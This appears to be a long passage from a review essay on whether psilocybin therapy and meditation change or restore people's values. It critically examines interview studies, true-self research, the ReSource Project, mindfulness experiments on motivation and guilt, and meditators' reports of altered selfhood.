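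Some participants also had reasons to abstain that had little to do with core values. One of the five said he wouldn't smoke because it would hurt his guides' feelings. The woman with the vine said she stayed off cigarettes after her first session only because the researchers required four days without smoking before the second. In counselling before they took any drug, two of the five had found it helpful to consider that they need not always be "smokers", so psilocybin may have strengthened a view of themselves that they had begun to form in counselling.

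### The cancer patients

Belser, Agin-Liebes and colleagues (2017) interviewed 13 people with cancer for *Patient Experiences of Psilocybin-Assisted Psychotherapy*. All 13 had taken part in a trial that Ross and colleagues (2016) describe in *Rapid and sustained symptom reduction following psilocybin treatment for anxiety and depression*. In that trial, 29 patients took psilocybin once and niacin once, in random order, and had psychotherapy. The interviews lasted up to two hours. Five took place within a week of the patient's last drug session and eight about a year later.

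All 13 patients described new priorities, and Belser and colleagues write that the patients had come to "remember" what mattered most to them. Several said that work, money and bills had distracted them from what mattered. Six reported a lasting change in their sense of identity, and one of them felt more in touch with "my real self". One woman, who also joined a gym and lost 30 pounds, said she had known before the study that she wanted to enjoy being alive, but was able to do it much more often afterwards.

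Her account is the easiest to believe, because she claimed a change in what she could do rather than in what she wanted. The others are harder to assess. The interviewer asked what the patients had hoped for and how the study had affected their lives, but the interview guide has no question about what they had valued before. Cancer also makes people reconsider their priorities, and the researchers did not interview similar patients who had not taken psilocybin.

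The same patients' accounts of religion show that "reconnection" can describe quite different histories. In *Cancer at the Dinner Table*, Swift and colleagues (2017) describe a young man they call Victor, who grew up as a Christian and gave up his faith when he was diagnosed with leukaemia. Psilocybin convinced him again that there was a spiritual realm. Another patient, Brenda, had never been religious, but she said she had "really connected with a spiritual side in myself", as if it had been there all along.

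People who take psychedelics outside clinics talk this way too. In *Perceptions of psychedelic personality change, determinants of use, setting and drug moderation*, Weiss, Sleep and colleagues (2023) asked 218 users to describe how their most intense experience had changed them. The researchers recruited online, with an advertisement that didn't mention drugs, to avoid attracting enthusiasts. They sorted the answers into 52 themes and then into eight broader groups, including one they named "Connection to Self". They expected a substantial share of the perceived changes to be false.

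### Kähönen's explanation

*Psychedelic unselfing* explains such reports with an idea from the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch. Murdoch imagines brooding at a window over an injury to her prestige, then noticing a hovering kestrel. For a moment she is aware only of the bird, and when she returns to her grievance, it seems less important. She calls this "unselfing". Kähönen thinks psychedelics can do something similar on a larger scale.

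In his account, a person first becomes less preoccupied with worries about themselves. The person then notices things those worries had crowded out, such as other people, nature or the whole course of their life. Finally, some of these become lasting motives. Each step makes the next possible but doesn't guarantee it. This would explain why the change so often feels like a return. For example, a patient who has loved her garden for thirty years may think about little except her next scan until her fear recedes and she notices the garden again.

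The evidence for the first step is reasonably good. Nine of the 13 cancer patients said they had lost their usual sense of self during the session. But losing that sense doesn't necessarily mean worrying about oneself less. One patient had the very self-concerned fear that he would never get back to normal.

For the second step, Kähönen relies mostly on what people say they thought about. He cites interviews with 12 patients who took psilocybin for depression, a third of whom had insights about the refugee crisis. This shows that those patients' attention moved beyond themselves, at least temporarily.

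For the third step, Kähönen reviews 15 studies of changes in values and finds a connection with self-transcendent experiences in 13. The connection was statistical in only seven of these. In the other six, it came from participants' descriptions or the researchers' own discussion. The review also includes the 2018 study of seven depressed men, whose fall in authoritarianism did not reappear in larger studies. Kähönen also cites a meta-analysis of 15 therapy studies, in which feelings of unity and connectedness predicted lasting benefits better than loss of the self did. If weakened self-concern were the main cause, one might have expected the reverse, although those studies measured health rather than values.

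Kähönen also suggests a mechanism besides unselfing (the weakening of self-concern), which is that psychedelics may strengthen whatever values people already hold. If a man's deepest value is getting rich, unselfing should make him care less about money, while amplification should make him care more. Kähönen acknowledges that cults such as Aum Shinrikyo used psychedelics with no apparent challenge to their values, which fits amplification better. But either mechanism should make someone whose deepest value is her family care more about her family, so the patients' accounts can't show which one is at work.

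Kähönen (2024), in *Epiphanies and aspirations*, adds that lasting change takes effort after the experience. He divides the process into an epiphany, an overwhelming experience of something's value, and aspiration, the philosopher Agnes Callard's term for the long effort to acquire a value. For example, Ben Goldsmith, a financier turned environmental activist, recalled that ayahuasca left him with an overwhelming desire to devote his life to environmental causes, but he still had to do the campaigning. An epiphany may reveal something new or revive a value that the person still professed but had stopped feeling.

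Some evidence supports this claim. Brenda took up meditation after her session to return to the feeling it had given her. In the 2018 Johns Hopkins trial, daily practice was a better predictor than mystical experience of the changes that friends noticed. But the claim is partly true by definition, because Kähönen holds that a robust change in values must include changes in how a person lives, and nobody can make those in a single afternoon.

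Having to work at change after a psychedelic epiphany may not protect a person's earlier values. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, contrast a pill that instantly makes someone patient and honest with a drug that assists her own efforts to become so. With the second, she has months to notice that she is losing something she cares about. But if an epiphany changed her values before the work began, she will judge her progress by the new ones.

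### Why a replacement can feel like a return

Many people believe that everyone has a "true self" beneath their habits and moods. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported three studies of how people decide what belongs to it. In the first, participants read about people whose behaviour had changed, and judged whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. They were more likely to say it did when they thought the behaviour was morally good. The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently, and participants tended to say the new behaviour reflected the true self when it fit their own values. In the third, the pattern held whether the behaviour came from feelings or beliefs, so participants weren't simply equating the true self with gut feeling.

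In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked which parts of the mind people consider most central to identity. In one of their five experiments, participants read about a man who received a partial brain transplant after an accident. In each version he lost a different faculty, such as the ability to recognise objects, his memories or his moral conscience. Participants thought he had changed most as a person when he lost his conscience. In another experiment, they imagined meeting a friend after 40 years apart, and changes in moral character again mattered most. Memory also mattered, but perception mattered much less.

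Suppose psilocybin does replace a man's values. Peter used to care about beating his colleagues, and now he cares about being gentle. Because he thinks gentleness is good, his gentle self seems to him to be the real one and his ambitious self false. He looks to his past for confirmation, which anyone who has lived fifty years can find, and remembers nursing an injured bird when he was nine but not cheating his brother at cards. He would sincerely say that the drug had returned him to himself.

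Had he become ruthless instead, and approved of it, he might have remembered the card game and forgotten the bird.

The interviews contain hints of this pattern. The smoker who felt she was going back to her earlier life believed she had been a better person then. Brenda described a spirituality she had never had before as a side of herself. But participants in the true-self experiments mostly judged other people in invented stories, so it is an inference that smokers and cancer patients judge themselves the same way.

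If the inference is right, the word "remembered" is poor evidence of whether a value is old or new. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of those who report a change have recovered an old value and half have acquired a new one. If 90% of the first group and 80% of the second say they "remembered" it, hearing someone say so raises the chance of recovery only from 50% to 53% (0.9/(0.9 + 0.8)). If an old diary would mention the value in 60% of recoveries and 10% of replacements, finding such a diary would raise the chance from 50% to 86%. Few people have such a diary, but it may be better evidence than their saying they "remembered" the value, which nearly everyone does.

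### Telling the two apart

The obvious remedy is to record people's values beforehand. A single rating of each value won't be enough, because a value that has faded and one that was never there may both score low. It would help to ask people separately how important each value is to them and how well they live up to it. Three smokers might then rate health like this, from 0 to 10.

| | Importance, before and after | Living up to it, before and after |
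|---|---|---|
| Always cared, now acts on it | 9, 9 | 2, 8 |
| Used to care, then stopped, and cares again | 3, 9 | 2, 8 |
| Never cared until now | 3, 9 | 2, 8 |

The first smoker has kept her values and changed only her conduct. The second and third give identical answers, so a researcher would need earlier evidence to tell them apart.

What people did before taking a psychedelic can be evidence of whether they already held the values they say it returned them to. A woman who says she has rediscovered poetry may own poetry books with her name and a date written inside. Bank statements might show when someone last gave to charity. Such evidence can mislead, because people sometimes act against their values for years, but it doesn't depend on how they now remember their lives.

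Friends and relatives can also help, if researchers ask them what the person used to value. Weiss and colleagues mention an earlier study that used ratings by peers, and friends also rated participants in the 2018 Johns Hopkins trial. Ratings of someone's present character can show whether they have changed, but not whether they have returned to earlier values. To investigate that, a researcher could ask Peter's brother what Peter cared about at twenty, before telling him anything about the psilocybin. It would be best to ask for particular incidents, since the brother may also believe that Peter was good deep down.

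The strongest test would compare the values people say they remembered with a list they wrote before taking the drug. Each participant would list the values she thinks she has neglected and any she would be sorry to lose, then seal the list. Afterwards she would describe what she had remembered, and a judge who didn't know her would use the description to try to pick her list out of five. If judges succeeded much more often than one time in five, people would be recovering something particular to them. If judges did no better than chance, the "remembered" values would look more like something the treatment gives everyone, or like values so common that everyone had listed them.

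The smokers came close to doing this. Each of them composed a statement before taking psilocybin, and one man's was "For the love of life, I will quit forever." Noorani and colleagues report that seven participants thought their statement had been a major help, but don't report comparing the statements with what people later said they had remembered.

### The case for reconnection

Research on the true self gives us a reason to discount what people say about recovering their values, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Someone who tends to call every good change a discovery is still right when the change really was a discovery. Most of these people mentioned values that most adults already hold, such as health, family and kindness. A patient who says she remembered that she loves her children is very probably correct, but a claim to have remembered a spiritual side that nobody had noticed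 before needs more evidence.

The smokers have the best claim to have been returned to their own values. Before the pilot trial, those who later gave interviews had on average smoked for 31 years and tried to quit seven times. These attempts are the kind of evidence a sceptic should ask for, because they show that the smokers wanted to quit before they took the drug. Three of them also said that if they hadn't clearly intended to quit, the sessions could have led them to carry on smoking. One explained that psilocybin made many everyday concerns, including smoking, seem trivial. On this account, the drug helped them change, but they changed in the direction they had already wanted.

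A larger trial supports this with better measurements. Johnson, Naudé and colleagues (2026), in *Psilocybin or Nicotine Patch for Smoking Cessation*, randomly assigned 82 smokers to a single high dose of psilocybin or a course of nicotine patches, with the same counselling programme. At the start, participants rated their readiness to quit at 9.4 out of 10 on average. Six months later, 40.5% of the psilocybin group had stayed off cigarettes since the first two weeks, compared with 10% of the patch group. The drug may not explain the whole difference, because everyone knew which treatment they had received and the psilocybin group spent about 30 hours with staff, against 17 for the patch group. Still, these people moved towards a goal that the researchers had recorded beforehand, and for them "reconnection" may simply mean doing what they had long wanted to do.

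That doesn't show how they ranked the wish to quit against everything else they cared about. One of the five smokers who returned to their core values had once gone back to cigarettes because smoking was part of his relationship with his father. He had valued that closeness as well as his health. If psilocybin made him put his health first, it changed the order of his values, though his volunteering for the trial suggests he had already decided to put it first.

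Victor's case is harder because, although there is little reason to doubt that he once had the faith he described, he had abandoned it for a reason. When he fell ill at 17, he decided that chemotherapy would save him and Jesus Christ would not. Psilocybin brought him closer to who he was before the diagnosis, and further from who he became after thinking about his faith and changing his mind. Before the diagnosis he would probably have welcomed this result, but after losing his faith he might have seen it as a step backward.

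## Meditation training and its measured effects on motivation and care for others

The psilocybin studies relied mostly on self-reports. Meditation researchers have more often measured behavior, for example by giving people money to keep or donate. They have followed some people through months of training and tested others a few minutes after a single exercise. Compassion training made people somewhat more generous, but short breathing exercises left people less keen to start a task or to make amends for hurting someone.

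### Nine months of training in the ReSource Project

The most informative training study is the ReSource Project, which separated kinds of practice that most courses mix together. Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, report how it affected 332 adults aged 20 to 55. The training came in three modules of three months each:

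- Presence trained attention to the breath, the body and the present moment.
- Affect cultivated gratitude, care and compassion, and taught people to accept difficult emotions.
- Perspective taught people to observe their own thinking and to see things from other people's point of view.

Each module began with a three-day retreat, followed by weekly meetings with a teacher and about half an hour of practice a day. Two groups of about 80 people each took Presence first and then the other two modules in opposite orders. A third group of 81 took only Affect, and 90 controls took the tests without training. *Differential Effects of Attention-, Compassion-, and Socio-Cognitively Based Mental Practices* reports that the project told its teachers not to allude to compassion during Presence. Without that rule, any kindness that followed this attention training might have resulted from what the teachers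 said.

Participants took the same tests before the training and after each module. In one test, they received €50 and decided how much to give to various charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one of their decisions. In another, they steered a figure through a maze towards a reward and could use up their own keys to help another player. The researchers combined results from these and similar tasks, a few of them hypothetical, into a score for altruistic behaviour. Separate questionnaires asked participants how helpful and caring they were. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more each module raised these scores than no training did.

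| Module | Altruistic behaviour | Self-described helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | no significant difference | 0.27 |
| Affect | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Perspective | no significant difference | 0.36 |

A difference of 0.30 means that the average person who took Affect made a larger gain than about 62% of the controls. The effect is small, but it is a change in conduct, and it was about the same size whether Affect came first, second or last.

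People rated themselves as more helpful after every module, and after nine months this score was 0.64 standard deviations above its starting point. But there was almost no correlation (−0.02) between changes in how helpful people thought they were and changes in their behaviour. If the researchers had used only questionnaires, they would have concluded that three months of breath-focused meditation makes people kinder.

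The result for Affect has weaknesses too. People who have spent three months training compassion can guess what a donation task is for, and may give more because they feel they should. The money was real, but it came from the researchers. The controls also had no teacher or group, though this can't fully explain the result, because Presence and Perspective offered both without clearly raising generosity. However, the main analysis compared each module only with the controls, so it is better evidence that compassion training raises generosity than that the other two modules don't.

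The tests also measured how much people would pay to punish someone who had treated them or another player unfairly. This amount fell in every group, including the controls, probably because people had become familiar with the game.

### Retreats of one and three months

The Shamatha Project, an earlier and much more intensive study of 60 experienced meditators, inspired ReSource, according to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*. In 2007, half of the meditators spent three months at a retreat centre in Colorado while the other half continued their ordinary lives, then had their own retreat. *Shifting Baselines* says the researchers flew the waiting group in for each round of tests and gave them about three days to adjust to the altitude, so that the thin air and unfamiliar place would affect both groups.

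*Intensive training induces longitudinal changes in meditation state-related EEG oscillatory activity* reports that participants on retreat practised attention on their own for five to six hours a day. They also did exercises to cultivate loving-kindness, compassion, joy in other people's happiness, and equanimity. They met twice a day for group practice and discussion with a Buddhist teacher, B. Alan Wallace, and saw him privately once a week.

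The project's researchers filmed participants' faces while they watched scenes of people suffering. After the retreat, those who had trained were more likely than the waiting group to look sad, and showed less anger, contempt and disgust. Three months of meditation evidently hadn't flattened their emotions in general. But the design can't separate the effects of the attention practice, the compassion practice and Wallace's teaching. A follow-up seven years later tested attention, so it doesn't show whether participants still responded to suffering in the same way.

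The results of a one-month retreat are less clearly positive. In *Psychological Effects of a 1-Month Meditation Retreat on Experienced Meditators*, Montero-Marin, Puebla-Guedea and colleagues (2016) followed 19 people through a silent Vipassana retreat (a Buddhist practice of closely observing one's own experience) with eight or nine hours of meditation a day, and compared them with 19 similar meditators who stayed at home. The retreatants became more cooperative, felt better, and scored higher on non-attachment, meaning they clung less to things and experiences. But they also scored lower on reward-dependence and self-directedness.

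In the questionnaire, reward-dependence is roughly how much a person relies on attachment to others and on their approval. Self-directedness is how well someone steers their behaviour by goals they have chosen. Many people would count a fall in self-directedness as a loss, though Montero-Marin and colleagues conclude that the retreat seems to improve personality. Their analysis links the fall to the rise in non-attachment, as one might expect if people pursue their goals partly because they are attached to them.

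This is suggestive at best. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the retreat, and they gave many questionnaires to only 19 people, so some of the differences may be chance. People who have just spent a month in silence on someone else's timetable have also had little opportunity to direct themselves, so the score might recover once they are back at work.

### Less motivation, but no worse performance

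Researchers can easily assign people at random to a short meditation exercise, though it can't show what a month of practice does. In *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance*, Hafenbrack and Vohs (2018) had people listen to a recording for 8 to 15 minutes. In the mindfulness groups, a voice told them to attend to their breathing or bodily sensations. The comparison groups usually heard instructions to think about whatever came to mind, but in the third experiment they read the news or wrote about their month. Participants then learned what task they would do next, and said how motivated they were to do it and how long they would be willing to spend on it.

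| Participants | Task | Motivation after mindfulness | Performance after mindfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 Americans | solving anagrams | 0.46 lower | not measured |
| 148 young workers in France | editing a student's cover letters | 0.34 lower | no clear difference |
| 199 Americans | solving anagrams | 0.39 lower | 0.40 higher |
| 90 Americans | copying out legal text, with a chance of a bonus | 0.47 lower | no clear difference |

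Hafenbrack and Vohs also pooled their results, including unpublished experiments. Across six experiments with 745 people, motivation was 0.28 standard deviations lower after mindfulness. This drop is smaller than in any of the four experiments in the table, so the unpublished ones must have found smaller effects, and 0.28 is the more reliable estimate. Across 14 experiments with 1,588 people, performance was 0.07 standard deviations higher, which could easily be due to chance.

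People usually do a task worse when they are less motivated to do it. A fifth experiment suggested why people who had meditated didn't. They felt more detached from their worries, and those who felt detached reported concentrating better on the task. Hafenbrack and Vohs think this made up for the lost motivation. But the researchers set the task and expected everyone to do it. At home, people who don't feel like starting a task can put it off, however well they would have done it.

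The tasks were also rather pointless. Hafenbrack and Vohs suggest that meditation may have helped people notice how little they cared about anagrams, and that it might increase motivation for things they do care about. If so, their values would be intact, and might even have more influence than before.

In *No Effects of a Brief Mindfulness Intervention on Controlled Motivation and Amotivation* (2022), Oberleiter, Wainig and colleagues asked people to name a personal goal for the next seven days, and measured their motivation for it before and after either a ten-minute guided meditation or a video about the history of emojis. Meditation raised autonomous motivation, which means wanting to do something because one enjoys or values it, by 0.48 standard deviations. It had no real effect on motivation from outside pressure. Oberleiter and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Donald, Bradshaw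 and Ryan (2020), in which mindfulness training raised autonomous motivation by almost exactly the same amount.

The trial's analysis leaves out 56 of the 147 people it randomised, because they dropped out or skipped too much of the recording. This is a serious flaw, since the people who sit through ten minutes of meditation may be the ones it works on. Still, the two sets of experiments are fairly consistent, because a person who has just meditated may be less willing to do a stranger's anagrams but keener to finish her own essay.

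### Guilt and making amends

People don't choose all the things they have reason to do. A man who forgets his friend's birthday has a reason to make it up to her even if that wasn't one of his goals for the week, and his guilt will often make him aware of it. *Got Guilt?*, from the Foster School of Business, describes guilt as what people feel when they have harmed others by breaking their own moral standards. Guilt therefore depends on values a person already has, and it motivates them to act on those values after failing to.

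Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal (2022), in *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation*, ran eight experiments with more than 1,400 people to study what happens when meditation relieves guilt. In the first, participants wrote about either something that had made them feel guilty or the previous day, then listened to eight minutes of either breathing meditation or instructions to let their minds wander. Those who meditated felt less guilty, whichever subject they had written about.

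Other experiments tested whether people who had meditated would also do less to make amends. The University of Washington's *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt, leading to unintended negative social consequences* (2022) describes two in which everyone wrote about a time they had wronged someone, then divided an imaginary $100 between a birthday present for that person, a charity for flood victims and themselves. People who had meditated gave about 17% less to the person they had wronged. Hafenbrack, who led the research, compares a short meditation to taking an aspirin for a headache.

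The final experiment compared breathing meditation with loving-kindness meditation, in which people picture others and wish them well. After loving-kindness meditation, people were more inclined to contact, apologise to and make up with the person they had harmed. They also thought more about others and felt more love, which statistically accounted for the difference. The experiment had no group that didn't meditate, so loving-kindness meditation may have made people readier to apologise, or it may only have avoided making them less ready, as the breathing exercise did.

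The money was imaginary, and participants reported only their intentions to apologise. With a real friend waiting for a call, the guilt might return within the hour. Relieving guilt also isn't always bad, because some people keep apologising for things that weren't their fault. But people who use a meditation app to feel less stressed have not agreed to feel less sorry when they hurt someone, and many would object if told this might happen.

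### Helping, and how people see themselves

Mindfulness doesn't generally make people less kind. Hafenbrack also co-wrote a 2020 paper reporting that it increased helping. In pooled data from 29 comparisons with 3,100 people, mindfulness training without ethical teaching raised helpful behaviour by about 0.43 standard deviations. The increase was reliable for compassionate help to someone in distress, but not for generosity.

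Poulin and colleagues (2021), in *Minding Your Own Business?*, proposed that meditation's effect on helping depends on whether people see themselves mainly as separate individuals or as members of families and groups. They had 366 American students listen to 15 minutes of instructions for either breathing meditation or mind-wandering, then invited them to stuff envelopes for a charity that helps poor and homeless people. Compared with the mind-wandering group, students who meditated stuffed 15% fewer envelopes if they saw themselves as more independent and 17% more if they saw themselves as more connected to others.

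In a second study, 325 students first clicked on the pronouns in a story told with either "I" or "we", a task meant to put them briefly in that frame of mind. Meditation then lowered the odds of volunteering to chat online with possible donors after the "I" story, and raised them by 40% after the "we" story. University at Buffalo's *Mindfulness can make you selfish* (2021) gives the drop after the "I" story as 33%, but the published odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to 23%.

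The evidence for this theory is much weaker than the published statistics suggest. The researchers designed the first study for another purpose and tested the theory on its data afterwards. They also used a model that assumes the variance in the number of envelopes equals the average. One student stuffed 158 and many stuffed none, and in a later study with the same task the variance was about 15 times the average. If the ratio was similar in the first study, the true margin of error is about four times the published one, and the 15% drop could be due to chance.

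The second study has a similar problem. Only 30% of the students volunteered, about a hundred people across four groups. An ordinary calculation gives a margin of error too wide to rule out that meditation had the same effect after both stories. The published margin is far narrower because the researchers adjusted for differences between the spring and summer terms, using a method that is unreliable with only two terms.

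The later study, Poulin, Ministero and colleagues' *Trait Mindfulness and Prosocial Behavior*, involved no meditation. Among 149 students, those who were more mindful in everyday life stuffed more envelopes if they identified strongly with their groups, or if they were not very individualistic. Across the whole sample, mindfulness and envelope stuffing were not significantly related. The study used a similar statistical model, so it doesn't resolve the question. A large replication with a simpler analysis would be more useful than another variation.

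Meditation can also affect how highly people think of themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self* describes two experiments that Jochen Gebauer and colleagues published in 2018. The first followed 93 yoga students in Germany over 15 weeks and compared their answers just after a class with those from weeks when they had not practised for at least a day. After class, they had higher self-esteem and were more inclined to think they were better at yoga than their classmates. They also scored higher on communal narcissism, an inflated view of how much good one does for others. The second experiment, with 162 meditators, found similar self-enhancement after loving-kindness meditation.

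The experiments' online supplement, *Yoga and Meditation Boost Self-Enhancement*, reports no significant effect of yoga on the kind of narcissism that involves wanting authority and attention. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement*, repeated both experiments with 97 yoga students and 300 university students in Canada, and again found more self-enhancement. Gebauer's explanation is that people overrate themselves at whatever has become central to their identity. The new data did not clearly support this, but the old and new data combined did. FORRT's *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

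Communal narcissism may help explain the odd result from the ReSource Project. If practice makes people think more highly of the good they do, they will describe themselves as more helpful after any module, whether or not they help more. Long-term meditators who report having become more compassionate may be overestimating the change for the same reason.

### Can quieting an emotion weaken a value?

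Suppose Anna misses a Sunday visit to her father because she stayed in bed. By the afternoon she feels guilty and means to ring him. She has recently taken up meditation, so she first spends ten minutes focusing on her breath. The guilt fades, the call no longer seems urgent, and she doesn't make it. She has lost the feeling that would have made her act on her concern for her father, although she hasn't decided that he matters less and might still rate his happiness as highly as ever on a questionnaire.

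This hardly matters if it happens once. But if it happens every time she lets him down, he will hear from her less and less, and after a few years it will be hard to say in what sense she still cares.

Craving may work in a similar way. A man kept awake by wanting a promotion might meditate to stop wanting it, and find a year later that he has also stopped working on his novel, because the same restlessness drove both. He chose to give up the wanting without considering how that might affect his writing. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals depends on their being able to foresee how a change will affect them. These two people could not, because they didn't know how much of what they valued depended on feelings they disliked.

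The guilt experiments support this account directly, since people who felt less guilty were less inclined to make amends. In the ReSource Project, compassion training clearly raised generosity but training in understanding others' points of view did not, which supports the account's premise that feelings move people to act.

The experiments on tasks fit less well. Lower motivation went with thinking less about the future and feeling less alert and active, but not with changes in pleasant or unpleasant emotions. Hafenbrack and Vohs asked about alertness only after the task, so they can't be sure that it fell before motivation did. In Poulin's first two studies, meditation had no effect on how much compassion students felt for the people the charity helped, so if it changed their helping, it did so in some other way. Oberleiter and colleagues found that people became keener on a goal they had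 chosen for themselves, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if calm made people care less about everything they valued.

The Presence result from the ReSource Project is perhaps the hardest for the account to explain. About 150 people spent three months training their attention without any compassion practice. If calming the mind generally weakened concern for others, they should have become less generous, and a fall of even a quarter of a standard deviation would probably have shown up, but none did. However, none of them had wronged the strangers they were giving to, so guilt played no part in those decisions. The training could still have made them slower to apologise to people they had wronged, even if it didn't change their generosity.

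A more general objection is that brief exercises are weak evidence about long practice, because an activity's immediate effect can be the reverse of its lasting one. Runners are slower the day after a marathon, for example, even though a year of training makes them faster. Most of the people in these experiments were not experienced meditators, and researchers tested them within minutes. Hafenbrack and Vohs say they don't know whether people who have meditated for years would lose motivation in the same way. Long-term meditators might be more motivated because they are healthier and happier, or they might meditate whenever they are under stress and lose some motivation each time.

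The second possibility is more worrying for Anna, because when she most wants to calm down, she often has something to put right. The fall in self-directedness on the Vipassana retreat is slight evidence that some effects may build up in experienced meditators, and some practitioners report losing motivation altogether. But no long trial has tested this properly. Researchers could randomly assign people to a year of breathing meditation, a year of compassion practice or neither, and record what they do when they have let someone down.

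On present evidence, the account is plausible for guilt in the short term but largely untested for craving or for years of practice. It also suggests that, as a simple precaution, Anna could call her father before meditating.

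## Meditators who reported changes in self, motivation or worldview

The most detailed accounts of how years of meditation can change a person's motives come from interviews with Buddhist meditators who ran into difficulties. Short experiments can't show these effects.

Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *The varieties of contemplative experience*, interviewed 60 Western meditators, 20 each from the Theravāda, Zen and Tibetan traditions, and 32 experts, who were meditation teachers or clinicians. They asked the meditators open questions, such as whether meditation had led to anything unexpected or difficult, and sorted the answers into 59 kinds of experience in seven domains: thinking, perception, emotion, the body, motivation, the sense of self and social life. Among the meditators, 43% had practised for more than 10,000 hours and 60% taught meditation.

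| Change | Practitioners who reported it |
|---|---|
| Motivation or goals | 78% |
| Sense of self (any kind) | 75% |
| Worldview | 48% |
| Effort or striving | 42% |
| Doubt, faith, trust or commitment | 40% |
| Loss of enjoyment, or of the drive to pursue goals | 18% |

The researchers deliberately recruited people who had had difficulties, and left out four who turned out not to have had any, so these figures don't show how common such changes are among meditators. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* (Baer, Crane and colleagues, 2019) cites an online survey with a broader sample, in which about a quarter of 342 meditators reported unwanted effects and about 1% had stopped meditating because of them. But those effects were mostly problems such as anxiety and pain, so the survey gives little evidence of how often meditators' goals change.

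The motivation category is also so broad that it could include both a woman who no longer wants a promotion and a man who has switched to another kind of meditation. "Effort" mostly refers to how hard people tried when they meditated, which has little to do with their values. The 18% who lost enjoyment or drive are more worrying, because most people would want to keep both.

To judge whether meditation was responsible, Lindahl and colleagues used criteria that drug regulators apply to suspected side effects when no trial is available. Practitioners answered questions on six of the criteria. For example, 85% said their difficulties began during or soon after meditation, 60% said the difficulties eased when they practised less, and 61% said the difficulties returned when they resumed practice. Practitioners met four of the six criteria on average, and two were enough for inclusion. The experts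 had seen 56 of the 59 kinds of experience in their own students.

This is decent evidence that meditation caused some of the difficulties, especially those that come and go, like seeing lights. The evidence is weaker for changes in goals. Someone who decides on retreat to leave his job may already have left it by the time he cuts back on meditation, so no one can observe the change easing or returning. The criteria also applied to each person's difficulties as a whole, not to each change separately. And people who take up Buddhist meditation often acquire a teacher, new friends and new ideas too. Lindahl and colleagues say it was sometimes hard to separate the effects of the technique from those of the worldview, values and relationships that came with it.

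### Six changes in the sense of self

Lindahl and Britton (2019), in *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here*, looked more closely at what people meant when they said their sense of self had changed. They added eight practitioners to the original 60. Although the interviewers hadn't asked about the self directly, 49 of the 68 described at least one of six changes in their sense of self.

| What changed | One person's account | People | Of these, impaired |
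|---|---|---|---|
| The story of who one is | A woman on retreat forgot her own name, and couldn't understand how other people knew which ice cream they liked | 15 | 8 |
| The feeling that one's thoughts, emotions and body are one's own | A man noticed anger in himself, but it didn't seem to be his | 10 | 3 |
| The feeling of being the one who acts | A woman doing walking meditation "suddenly knew that nobody was walking" | 15 | 6 |
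| The feeling of being in one's body | A woman felt that she was stuck eight to ten inches to the right of hers | 16 | 7 |
| The boundary between oneself and other people or things | A man raking leaves felt that the rake, the trees and the sky were all him | 34 | 8 |
| The basic sense of existing | A woman came to believe that she had no shadow and that nobody could really see her | 14 | 7 |

"Impaired" here means having trouble with usual activities. Of the six changes, a change in boundaries was the most common and the least likely to impair people. People who had more of the changes were somewhat more likely to be impaired (a correlation of 0.35), but many were glad of what had happened. One woman, whose thoughts about herself no longer seemed real to her, described "an immense freedom".

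### How these changes could affect values

A change in someone's story about herself is the most direct threat to her values, because she may lose track of what she wants. The woman who forgot her name said she couldn't work out what she liked. If she had filled in Schwartz's questionnaire that week, her answers would have meant very little. Another woman felt her personality disintegrate "into dust". She concluded there was no point in working on it, and other people's reasons for carrying on no longer convinced her.

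Losing part of the story can also expose a motive. A Zen practitioner cleaning a sink noticed that he was doing it because it seemed like something a good Buddhist would do. He saw the same motive in everything he did for the rest of the day, which made him sad. If he had previously thought he simply cared about keeping the place clean, he had mistaken an instrumental value for a terminal one.

Feeling that one's thoughts belong to nobody could weaken values in a subtler way. Suppose a woman has planned for years to open a bakery. One morning she thinks of the bakery, and the thought seems no more hers than the noise of the traffic. The plan may stop motivating her even though nothing has persuaded her that it is a bad one. Many people meditate so that resentment and worry will affect them less in this way, but the change may also weaken wishes they wanted to keep. Or she might look for premises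 anyway, because she may be able to rank her options by a value without feeling that it is hers. The interviews can't show which outcome is more common, because nobody observed what the practitioners chose.

People who lost the feeling that they were the ones acting generally went on walking, eating and looking after themselves, so losing that feeling doesn't seem to change what people want. It might change how responsible they feel. A man who breaks a promise but believes that there was no one who broke it may not feel guilty, and the experiments on guilt suggest that he would be slower to put things right.

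A change in the boundaries of the self might make people care about more things, since a man who feels that the trees are part of him has a selfish reason to protect them. But a larger self can also give someone more to defend. Another man felt that his self had spread to his meditation cushion, and when people walked near it, he felt as if they were trampling on him.

The woman who felt she was outside her body had two young children. For a year she felt nothing for them, but she still put them to bed and kissed them goodnight, and her treatment of them would have looked unchanged to others. She compared the year to being in hell, which suggests that she still wanted to love her children and that this value had outlasted the feeling that normally went with it. Anna, however, stopped ringing her father once her guilt had faded. Routine may explain the difference, since children need putting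 to bed every night however their mother feels, while nobody reminds Anna to apologise.

The woman who thought she had no shadow had been on a retreat about "no-self", the Buddhist teaching that the self is in some sense an illusion. On the way home she froze two blocks from her door, and for the next nine years she was afraid to go out. She said she was too busy getting through each day to care what the experience had been. Her values may have been intact, but she could do little to act on them.

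### Delusion-like ideas

*I was trying to save the world* (Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33 of the same 68 practitioners had described "delusion-like ideas". The most common was a belief that one had special knowledge (13 people), followed by beliefs about being dead or dying (9). Others believed that somebody meant them harm or that they had an extraordinary mission. The term is deliberately broad. It includes beliefs that many Buddhists would find unremarkable, such as being in contact with a teacher who has no body, so the count doesn't mean that half of these people were psychotic.

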